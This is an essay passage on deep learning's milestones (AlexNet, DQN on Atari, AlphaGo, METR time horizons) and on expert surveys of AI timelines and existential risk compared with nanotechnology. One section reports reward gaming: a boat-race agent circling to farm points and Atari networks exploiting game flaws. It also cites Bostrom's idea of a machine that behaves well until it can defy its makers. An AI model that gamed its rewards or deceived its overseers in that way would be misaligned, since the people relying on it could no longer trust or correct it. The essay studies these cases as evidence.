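| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 5.0 |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | 3.1 |

The winning error rate fell almost four times as much in 2012 as in 2011. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without the Toronto network the contest would have recorded no progress that year. The organisers had changed some categories between contests, which makes comparisons between the early years a little uncertain. But Krizhevsky and his colleagues also tested their network on the 2010 photographs and got an error of 17.0%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner.

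The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between the two earlier contests. At that pace it would have reached 16.4% in about 2015, so the network brought nearly four years of progress at once, though two contests are too few to establish a reliable trend. Researchers had been training convolutional networks for decades, and deep networks had already improved speech recognition. The new ingredients were fast, cheap chips and a far larger set of labelled pictures. PASCAL VOC, the best-known earlier contest, had 20 categories and about 20,000 photographs.

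Other teams adopted deep convolutional networks almost immediately. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used such networks. Progress also continued at a similar pace. AlexNet made about 36% fewer errors than the previous winner, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 each made more than 40% fewer than the winner of the year before.

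The human error rate usually compared with these figures, 5.1%, comes from one person, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more at roughly one a minute. Google's 2014 network had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500. A second person, who practised on only 100 photographs, had an error rate of 12.0%. More than a third of the first person's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or species, and about a quarter came from not knowing that a category was on the list. At least one of the two people was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 photographs that both labelled.

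By 2015, a network had beaten one trained person at a task that most people would do badly. Google's 2014 network made mistakes that people did not. About a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and it had trouble with colour-filtered photographs. It also failed on some drawings, statues and soft toys.

### Learning Atari games from the screen

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) showed that a deep network could learn from a game's score. The score is a much vaguer guide than the labels on ImageNet's photographs, because points may come thousands of steps after the move that earned them. Mnih and his colleagues worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought soon afterwards.

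Their method estimates a quantity called Q, the total future reward that a player can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and then playing as well as possible. A player who knew Q could simply pick the action with the highest value. Nobody knows Q in advance, but its values have to be consistent with one another:

**Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]**

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the network's estimate for firing is 5.0. The program fires, gains 1 point, and reaches a situation where the network's highest estimate for any action is 4.5. This result suggests that firing was worth 1 + 0.99 × 4.5, or about 5.46, so the program raises its estimate slightly.

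During training the program repeats these steps:

1. It shrinks the last four screens to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. A single still would not show which way a ball is moving.
2. The network turns these pixels into one Q estimate for each possible joystick action, of which the games have between 4 and 18.
3. The program takes the action with the highest estimate or, with some probability, a random one. It starts by acting entirely at random, and by the millionth frame it does so one time in ten.
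4. It stores what happened in a memory of the last million frames.
5. It draws 32 stored experiences at random and adjusts the weights to bring the estimates closer to their targets.

The memory matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order can get stuck. If it starts moving mostly left, for example, it will soon have few other examples to train on.

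DeepMind's team used the same design and the same settings for seven games, with one small exception. The program normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on those frames, so there it chose on every third. The designers gave it no information about any game beyond the pixels, the rewards, the end of a game and the list of legal actions. These are the average scores:

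| Game | Random play | Network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The network beat the human expert on three games, but in Seaquest it scored only about 6% of the expert's total. Mnih and colleagues attributed its worst results to the long-term strategy those games require. The expert had played each game for only about two hours, so the human scores were a modest standard. In 2015 the team published a larger test in *Nature*, in which the program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

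It failed almost completely at some of the others. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) covers two of the hardest, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb down ladders, jump across gaps and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points. A program that explores by pressing buttons at random hardly ever gets that far, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If the first reward required ten exact choices in a row among 18 actions, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Hosu and Rebedea got better results by starting the program from points that human players had reached, so that people in effect did the exploring.

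There was no well-known forecast of when a program would learn Atari games from pixels, but many researchers had doubted that this kind of learning would work. In the early 1990s a program called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this with chess, Go and draughts were less successful, and many came to believe that the method suited only backgammon, perhaps because the dice force a player to explore. Theorists had also shown that combining Q-learning with neural networks could make the estimates grow without limit. The 2013 scores were modest compared with a good player's, so the main surprise was that the training worked at all.

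### AlphaGo

Go players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. Chess has far fewer. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a good formula for Go. The best Go programs of the early 2010s played out many fast, partly random games from each position and counted the wins, and they reached the level of strong amateurs.

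*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), also from DeepMind, described AlphaGo, a program that used a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to judge positions.

The policy network first trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an internet server. After this training, it predicted the player's next move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy then played against older versions of itself, and the team adjusted its weights to make the moves from games it won more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

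The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program had played against itself. Positions from the same game are nearly alike and share one result, so a network trained on whole games would tend to memorise them. DeepMind's Atari program had dealt with a similar problem by training on random samples from its memory.

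During play, AlphaGo combines the two networks in a tree search. It repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, preferring moves with good results so far, plus a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the probability the policy network gives a move, and N is how often the search has already tried it. P / (1 + N) is 0.04 for a move with P = 0.4 and nine earlier tries, but 0.1 for an untried move with P = 0.1, so the search keeps exploring moves it has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout and uses the average to update every move in the line. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

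According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and, in October 2015, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a far stronger professional than Fan, who had predicted that he would win at least four himself.

### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Silver and colleagues described a program's victory over a professional on the full-sized board as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Bostrom's 2014 guess that it would take about ten years to beat the world champion was therefore in line with what people who followed computer Go expected.

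Some researchers argued at the time, with some justification, that AlphaGo fitted the earlier trend once one counted hardware and investment. For the match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Training its networks had taken 50 graphics chips about a month in all, or roughly 1,450 chip-days, compared with about 12 for AlexNet. The article describing AlphaGo has twenty authors, whereas one or two enthusiasts had written many of the earlier Go programs. Forecasters who extended the old rate of improvement implicitly assumed that the old level of effort would continue.

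But the hardware used during play accounts for only part of the gap. On the rating scale DeepMind's team used, Crazy Stone, the best rival program, was rated 1,929. AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on a single machine with eight graphics chips, about level with Fan Hui at 2,908, and 3,140 with 176 chips. So 22 times as many graphics chips added 250 points to a lead that was already 961. Most of the lead came from what the networks had learned, and training them took a great deal of computing.

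The trend argument therefore makes AlphaGo easier to explain, but the forecasts were still wrong. Forecasting when a machine would beat Lee Sedol required predicting the investment as well as the technique. The opposite happened in molecular manufacturing, where forecasters predicted progress but the money did not come.

### Why the results mattered for existential risk

One method had worked on three very different problems. The networks of 2012 to 2016 all learned by small adjustments to millions of weights, on similar chips, and mostly in convolutional layers that researchers had first developed for images. Mnih and colleagues gave the recent successes in vision and speech as their reason for trying deep networks on games. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had instead relied on special chess chips and a large store of hand-made chess knowledge, and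 its success did not help computers recognise images.

If one method works widely, faster chips or better training methods will help with many tasks at once, including some that no program can yet do. Anyone who accepts this should raise their estimate of the probability that very capable AI will arrive by more than progress in Go alone would justify. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, suggested in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that a few highly general approaches might be enough to produce transformative AI, and that expert surveys could miss this.

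The training method was more general than the systems it produced. DeepMind trained a new network for each Atari game, and a network that had mastered Pong was useless at Breakout. AlphaGo needed human games, the rules of Go and some hand-made inputs, such as how close each group of stones was to capture. A sceptic could reasonably say that engineers had found a good tool for building narrow systems. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known deep learning researchers, compared working on the danger of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He knew these results well, so familiarity with them was not enough to make people fear AI.

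Programs trained on rewards also behaved in ways their designers had not intended, which is more directly relevant to the danger of AI. An earlier team had evolved networks to play Atari games by running them repeatedly from the same starting state, and some of these networks exploited flaws in the games. Mnih and colleagues thought such tricks were unlikely to survive small disturbances, and tested their own program with one action in twenty chosen at random. In December 2016 OpenAI, a new research laboratory, described a program that was supposed to win a boat race. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

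This is a small, real example of Yudkowsky's worry about smiling faces, but it is weak evidence for catastrophe. The researchers noticed the fault at once because the boat was on fire, and the program had no way to represent that anyone wanted something else from it. Bostrom described a more troubling case, a machine that understands its makers and behaves well until it is strong enough to defy them, which no system of that period could do.

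The networks were also hard to inspect. Engineers can read a hand-written program line by line, but they can't tell what a network does by reading its 60 million weights. To find out where Google's network went wrong, Russakovsky and colleagues sorted about a hundred of its mistakes by hand. Researchers did have some tools. The team that won ImageNet in 2013 chose its network's design with a technique for picturing what the layers respond to, and DeepMind plotted how its program's estimates rose in Seaquest as a torpedo neared an enemy. But in 2013 researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image network misidentify a photograph, and nobody had predicted this from the weights.

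AlphaGo gave a more public example in its second game against Lee, when it made a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. DeepMind later said that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. The move turned out to be excellent. People who misjudged a move in Go would have similar trouble judging the plans of a more capable machine.

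### What the results left open

All three systems worked in closed settings. A Go program is given the exact rules and can try millions of moves without consequences. An Atari program can lose thousands of games and start again, and the game already keeps score. People who run a company or conduct research have none of these advantages. The poor scores in Seaquest and the failure in Montezuma's Revenge suggested that the methods of 2013 worked badly when a task required long plans, even in a game.

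These results did not involve language. Networks were improving at speech recognition and translation, but none could hold a sensible conversation or follow written instructions for an unfamiliar task. Google's 2014 image network could not even use the words printed on a container to identify its contents.

By 2016, no one had shown that a capable AI would be dangerous. The results mostly made the arrival of such an AI seem more likely, and only the boat and the Atari exploits bore on the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. People who already found Bostrom's reasoning convincing had good grounds to worry sooner, but those who thought machines would simply do as they were told had little reason to change their minds.

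### The evidence as it reads in 2026

Later work removed several of the limits. In 2017 a new version of AlphaGo learned from the rules alone, without human games, and won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee. In 2020 researchers reported success on 57 Atari games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning. Their system used an extra controller to adjust how it learned each game.

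The greatest change came through language. Developers trained very large networks to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then trained them further with rewards. The resulting models can write, program and follow instructions. This supports the guess that one general method would work on different tasks, but few people in 2016 expected that to happen through text. DeepMind's successes had suggested that agents would learn from scratch in games, with little human data.

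METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The measurements start with models from 2019, so they exclude AlphaGo, which could not have attempted the tasks anyway.

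In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of November 2026, and concluded that the models are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

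The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the estimates of human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

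Forecasters are still underestimating the pace of progress, as they did with Go. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. The horizon of a working week reported in November is well past her 24 hours, though METR had by then added longer tasks to its tests.

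These results strengthen the 2016 argument from generality and weaken the objection that networks could manage only closed games. But they do not change how much was known in 2016. The same three results would have been on record even if progress had stalled in 2017, as it had in earlier periods of enthusiasm about AI.

Intelligence explosions are also less abstract than they were. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a separate METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer. That is far from the overnight leap Yudkowsky once imagined, but it is a measurable case of AI helping to build better AI, which nobody had in 2016.

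Reinforcement learning still needs a score, a weakness it had in the Atari experiments. It has brought the largest gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to questions such as which line of research to pursue. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, although within a year the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI reported that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

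## Expert surveys and probability estimates before and after the breakthroughs

If deep learning's results moved AI up the ranking of existential risks, experts should have begun to predict earlier dates for human-level AI after 2012, or higher odds of a bad outcome from it. Researchers have asked AI experts both questions several times. They have asked about nanotechnology much less often, but one group gave probability estimates for both technologies in 2008, four years before AlexNet.

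### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 a conference on global catastrophic risks met in Oxford. It opened with a launch party for the collection in which Phoenix and Treder wrote about nanotechnology and Yudkowsky about AI, and Yudkowsky gave a talk the next day. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, and Bostrom himself passed round an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

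| Cause of death, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Largest single nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The survey put the two technologies level as causes of extinction, or nanotechnology slightly ahead if accidents are included. Bostrom had put nanotechnology first and superintelligence fourth in 2002, so AI seems to have caught up before deep learning's first famous successes. The two sources aren't directly comparable, though, because Bostrom's list was one person's judgment, the survey collected the guesses of many others, and Bostrom gave no separate figures for the two technologies.

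The participants thought nanotechnology weapons two and a half times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but they expected an AI disaster, if one happened, to be much worse. The ratios of their median estimates are only a rough guide, but they suggest that about half of the AI disasters they imagined would end in extinction, compared with a fifth of those from nanotechnology weapons. This fits the two chapters in the collection, because people who fight a war with cheap weapons usually want somebody to survive it, while the AI Yudkowsky describes has no reason to leave survivors.

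Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They did not report how many people answered. They plotted the individual answers, which varied widely, and left out blanks, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. If 100 people returned the form and 20 left a question blank for that reason, the true median would be about the 30th lowest of the 80 written answers, not the 40th, so the published figure would be too high.

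They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total estimate when a question splits a danger into parts. The questionnaire had two entries for nanotechnology and one for AI, which may have slightly raised nanotechnology's combined estimate. Participants also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to get the technologies into the right hands and use them against other catastrophes, much as Bostrom had hoped to use superintelligence.

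### Dates for human-level AI, 2006 to 2016

Surveys of when AI will match people long predate worries about deep learning. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

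Forecasts of human-level AI have always depended on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Three years later, 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field that aims to build human-level AI directly, gave even odds that a machine would do Nobel-quality research by 2045. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom received 35 answers at another specialist meeting, where the median estimate for human-level AI was 2050.

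Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe all these polls and a larger one of their own. They sent it out between November 2012 and spring 2013, while news of AlexNet was still spreading. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. Of 549 people, 170 replied:

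| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

More than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Enthusiasts for general AI were the most willing to reply and gave the earliest dates, so the overall median of 2040 mostly reflects their answers. Researchers with less connection to the subject gave 2050.

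Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches would contribute most to such a machine. Artificial neural networks came fourth, chosen by 40% of respondents, behind cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine separate modules for functions such as memory and planning) and algorithms copied from neuroscience. Few respondents, therefore, probably based their predicted dates on extrapolating from AlexNet.

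*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the next large survey, conducted in May and June 2016, two or three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey went to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. Of those asked about the pace of progress, 67% said it had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 10% said the opposite.

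The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues nevertheless gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061, two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's median. Grace and colleagues had asked about machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a harder test that should produce a later date. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition with a larger sample of specialists, and its medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. The median for the technical groups in Müller and Bostrom's poll was 2050.

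Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI did not move earlier between 2012 and 2016, and they may have moved later. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had noticed that their field was speeding up, and they expected AI to pass 20 of 32 milestones within ten years. But they didn't conclude that human-level AI was closer than the 2012 respondents had thought.

Their answers also depended on how Grace and colleagues worded the questions. Some respondents were asked in which year the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and others were asked what the chance would be after 10, 25 or 50 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the second produces later dates. Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a bigger difference. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to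 take over all occupations only within 122 years. These answers are hard to reconcile, since occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74.

These gaps are larger than any plausible effect of AlphaGo, so a modest shift towards earlier dates could have gone undetected, though a dramatic one probably would not have.

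Holden Karnofsky thought such surveys could miss how general the new methods were. But Open Philanthropy's estimate that year of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was no bolder than the researchers' own estimate of 10% within nine years. Someone at the organisation could therefore have accepted the surveys and still thought the subject urgent.

### When the dates finally moved

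The same pattern held until the end of the decade. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed authors from the same two conferences in late 2019 and used forecasts from 296 of them. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The 2016 answers, averaged the same way, came to 2058.

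Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. The 49 whose answers they could match had moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076. A group that small could have moved that far by chance, but there was certainly no rush towards earlier dates after three more years of progress.

In 2016, researchers expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, but in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may be the reason. Researchers seem to have updated their forecasts for some individual tasks without changing their forecast for when AI could do every task.

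Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and again in autumn 2023. In 2022 the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060, one year earlier than in 2016. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast from 2,778 researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but was still more than 90 years away.

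The later survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference. The framing effect was as strong as before, with one version of the question producing a median of 17 years and the other 34. Even the longer estimate was below the combined 37 years of 2022, so the shift looks real. It was oddly uneven, however, as the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

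The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest figures, collected in April and May 2026 from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence is a system that, in every non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional better than 90% of their peers on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected it in 2047.

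The 2050 date is therefore conditional. Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. The 2016 survey's date of 2061 falls within this range, although the panel had an easier definition and ten more years of evidence.

The panel also predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the institute was still collecting answers, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the experts' year-end figure.

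The shift of 2023 cannot explain a change in ranking that was complete by 2016. People who had put AI first before then were not relying on a consensus among AI researchers that the technology was close.

### How dangerous AI researchers thought it would be

Most of these surveys also addressed the second factor, danger after arrival, by asking what would happen if human-level AI arrived. Müller and Bostrom had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 18%. The average was 24% among the enthusiasts for general AI and 18% among the philosophers and theorists, but 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

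Grace and colleagues asked a very similar question in 2016, giving human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome, and the median answer was 5%. Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% in 2019. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked several versions. The median was 5% for one that covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

The mean estimate of the danger was 18% in 2013 and 16.2% in 2023, so respondents were about as worried in both surveys. However, the 2023 question did not tell them to assume that high-level AI would arrive. Comparing the 2013 mean with the 2023 median of 5% would wrongly suggest a sharp fall, because a minority with high answers can raise a mean far above the median.

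Another question was about a sudden jump in machine intelligence, an idea central to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments. In 2012 and 2013, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level. In 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* came out, the median machine learning researcher also said 10%. Apparently neither Bostrom's book nor AlphaGo had persuaded AI researchers to expect such a jump.

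Critics have objected to the extinction questions. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspect that the movement's concerns influenced the wording. Others claim that only a handful of people answered these questions. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that 95% to 97% of respondents in 2023 answered the two types of question about extinction, and that smaller groups for other questions were random samples. That settles the objection about numbers. The objection about wording is harder to dismiss, but a slant that stayed the same from 2016 to 2023 would distort the level of concern much more than the trend, which is nearly flat.

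### What became of the nanotechnology estimate

Few estimates of the risk from nanotechnology were published after 2008. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked at Bostrom's institute, estimated several existential risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human values at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He did not estimate nanotechnology separately but included it among other man-made risks, which he gave a combined chance of 1 in 50.

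So Ord considered AI at least five times as dangerous as nanotechnology, and probably more, because the 2% also covered the other risks in the category. These figures already account for the efforts he expected people to make against each danger.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, Ord reviewed what had changed in climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI since he finished *The Precipice*. He left nanotechnology out. AI had gone from playing games to writing essays and computer code, but he saw "no clear direction for the overall risk". He argued that language models are not agents by nature and have read an enormous amount about human values, so the classic scenario of Yudkowsky and Bostrom applies to them less directly. But the largest technology companies had begun to race one another. Governments had started to take the subject seriously, which he counted as good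 news. Ord rounds his estimates heavily, so a moderate change would not show. He kept his estimate despite the most impressive AI progress to date because he was also judging the danger and the human response to it.

The most detailed forecast for nanotechnology came in 2022 from Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities who wanted more people to work on the subject. His "advanced nanotechnology" includes softer, more cell-like machines, as long as they can make things about as well as the factories Drexler's followers hope for. He put the chance that it is possible in principle at 20% to 70%. For a factory closer to Drexler's design, with very good and very cheap products, he put it at 5% to 25%.

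Snodin guessed that 35 years of work had made perhaps a tenth of the progress needed for molecular manufacturing. At that pace, the rest would take another three centuries. He expected AI and a better-organised field to speed things up. Assuming that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, he estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive by about 2110.

He put the chance of nanotechnology arriving by 2040 at 4% to 5%, the sum of two estimates. The first was a 1% to 2% chance that it would arrive without transformative AI coming first. The second was a chance of about 3% that it would arrive after transformative AI. He got this by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that AI would then deliver it before 2040.

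Snodin's estimates imply that most of the chance of seeing advanced nanotechnology by 2040 depends on AI arriving first. Most lists of existential risks would count a disaster caused by such nanotechnology as an AI disaster. He also thought transformative AI was roughly ten times as likely to arrive by 2040 as nanotechnology developed without it. These are one person's estimates, and he called them "very made up and not stable", but he had spent about nine months of full-time work on the question.

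80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, relies heavily on Snodin's work in rating atomically precise manufacturing as a problem. It lists the problem as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. It accepts that the technology could put weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs within many people's reach. It gives the lower rating partly because the technology may not be feasible, investment is small, and outsiders would probably notice years of preparation before anyone succeeded. It also isn't sure that the technology would be bad on balance, since cheap medicine and better defensive weapons might lower other risks.

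None of these reasons implies that molecular manufacturing would be safe if it came. Most of them are about when it might come, or whether anyone can do something useful about it now. Snodin estimated that about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. 80,000 Hours thought there should be at least two or three, which is compatible with ranking the problem well below AI.

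### Which factor moved

These are the main estimates together. The catastrophe column mixes extinction with wider kinds of permanent disaster, because the questions did.

| Who estimated, and when | Technology | Arrival | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, conference participants | Nanotechnology | Not asked | 5% from weapons and 0.5% from accidents, by 2100 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, conference participants | AI | Not asked | 5% by 2100 |
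| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, 170 people | AI | 50% by 2040 | Mean 18%, if it arrives |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, 352 researchers | AI | 50% by 2061 | Median 5%, if it arrives |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, 296 researchers | AI | 50% by 2060 | Median 2%, if it arrives |
| Ord, 2020 | AI | Not given | 10% in a century |
| Ord, 2020 | Nanotechnology | Not given | Under 2% in a century |
| Snodin, 2022 | Nanotechnology | 4–5% by 2040 | Not given |
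| Grace and colleagues, 2023, 2,778 researchers | AI | 50% by 2047 | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, expert panel | AI | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 (80%) | Not given |

Between 2008 and 2020 the AI estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, while the nanotechnology estimate fell by more than 60%, from 5.5% to less than 2%. Proportionally, nanotechnology's fall contributed more to the gap than AI's rise. Part of AI's rise may also be due to a broader question, since the 2008 participants estimated only extinction, whereas Ord included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Much of what Bostrom feared from machines in 2002 was this kind of loss of control.

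An increase in the estimated chance of AI arriving by 2100 can explain very little of its rise among existential risks, because the estimate was already high. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 90% chance of high-level AI by 2075, and going from 90% to certainty would raise the overall risk by only a ninth. Estimates for earlier dates had more room to increase, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected high-level AI later than those surveyed in 2012 did, and they did not consider it more dangerous. If risk specialists raised their estimates of AI's chance of arrival or its danger before 2016, they did so on their own judgement.

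A lower chance that molecular manufacturing arrives could by itself explain the fall in nanotechnology's estimated risk. The 2008 survey did not ask participants how likely they thought molecular manufacturing was. If they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, their 5.5% risk estimate would imply an 11% chance of extinction given its arrival. Snodin's figures imply a little under a 25% chance of arrival by 2100, from about a 50% chance that it is feasible and a slightly less than 50% chance that it arrives by then if so. Multiplying by the same 11% gives about 2.7%, half the original risk.

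Cases in which AI comes first make up about two thirds of Snodin's estimate for 2040. If the same share applied over the century, excluding those cases would leave only about 0.9%. AI would then be more than five times as risky as nanotechnology, even if its own figure had stayed at 5% and nanofactories were still considered as dangerous as people feared in 2008.

The starting figure of 50% is invented, and the other figures come from different people who meant somewhat different things, so 0.9% is not an estimate of the actual risk. But the calculation does show that doubts about molecular manufacturing and the habit of counting its disasters under AI are together large enough to produce the gap. The doubts are due in good part to the lack of results. The habit rests on an argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already made by 2003.

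### How much weight the numbers can bear

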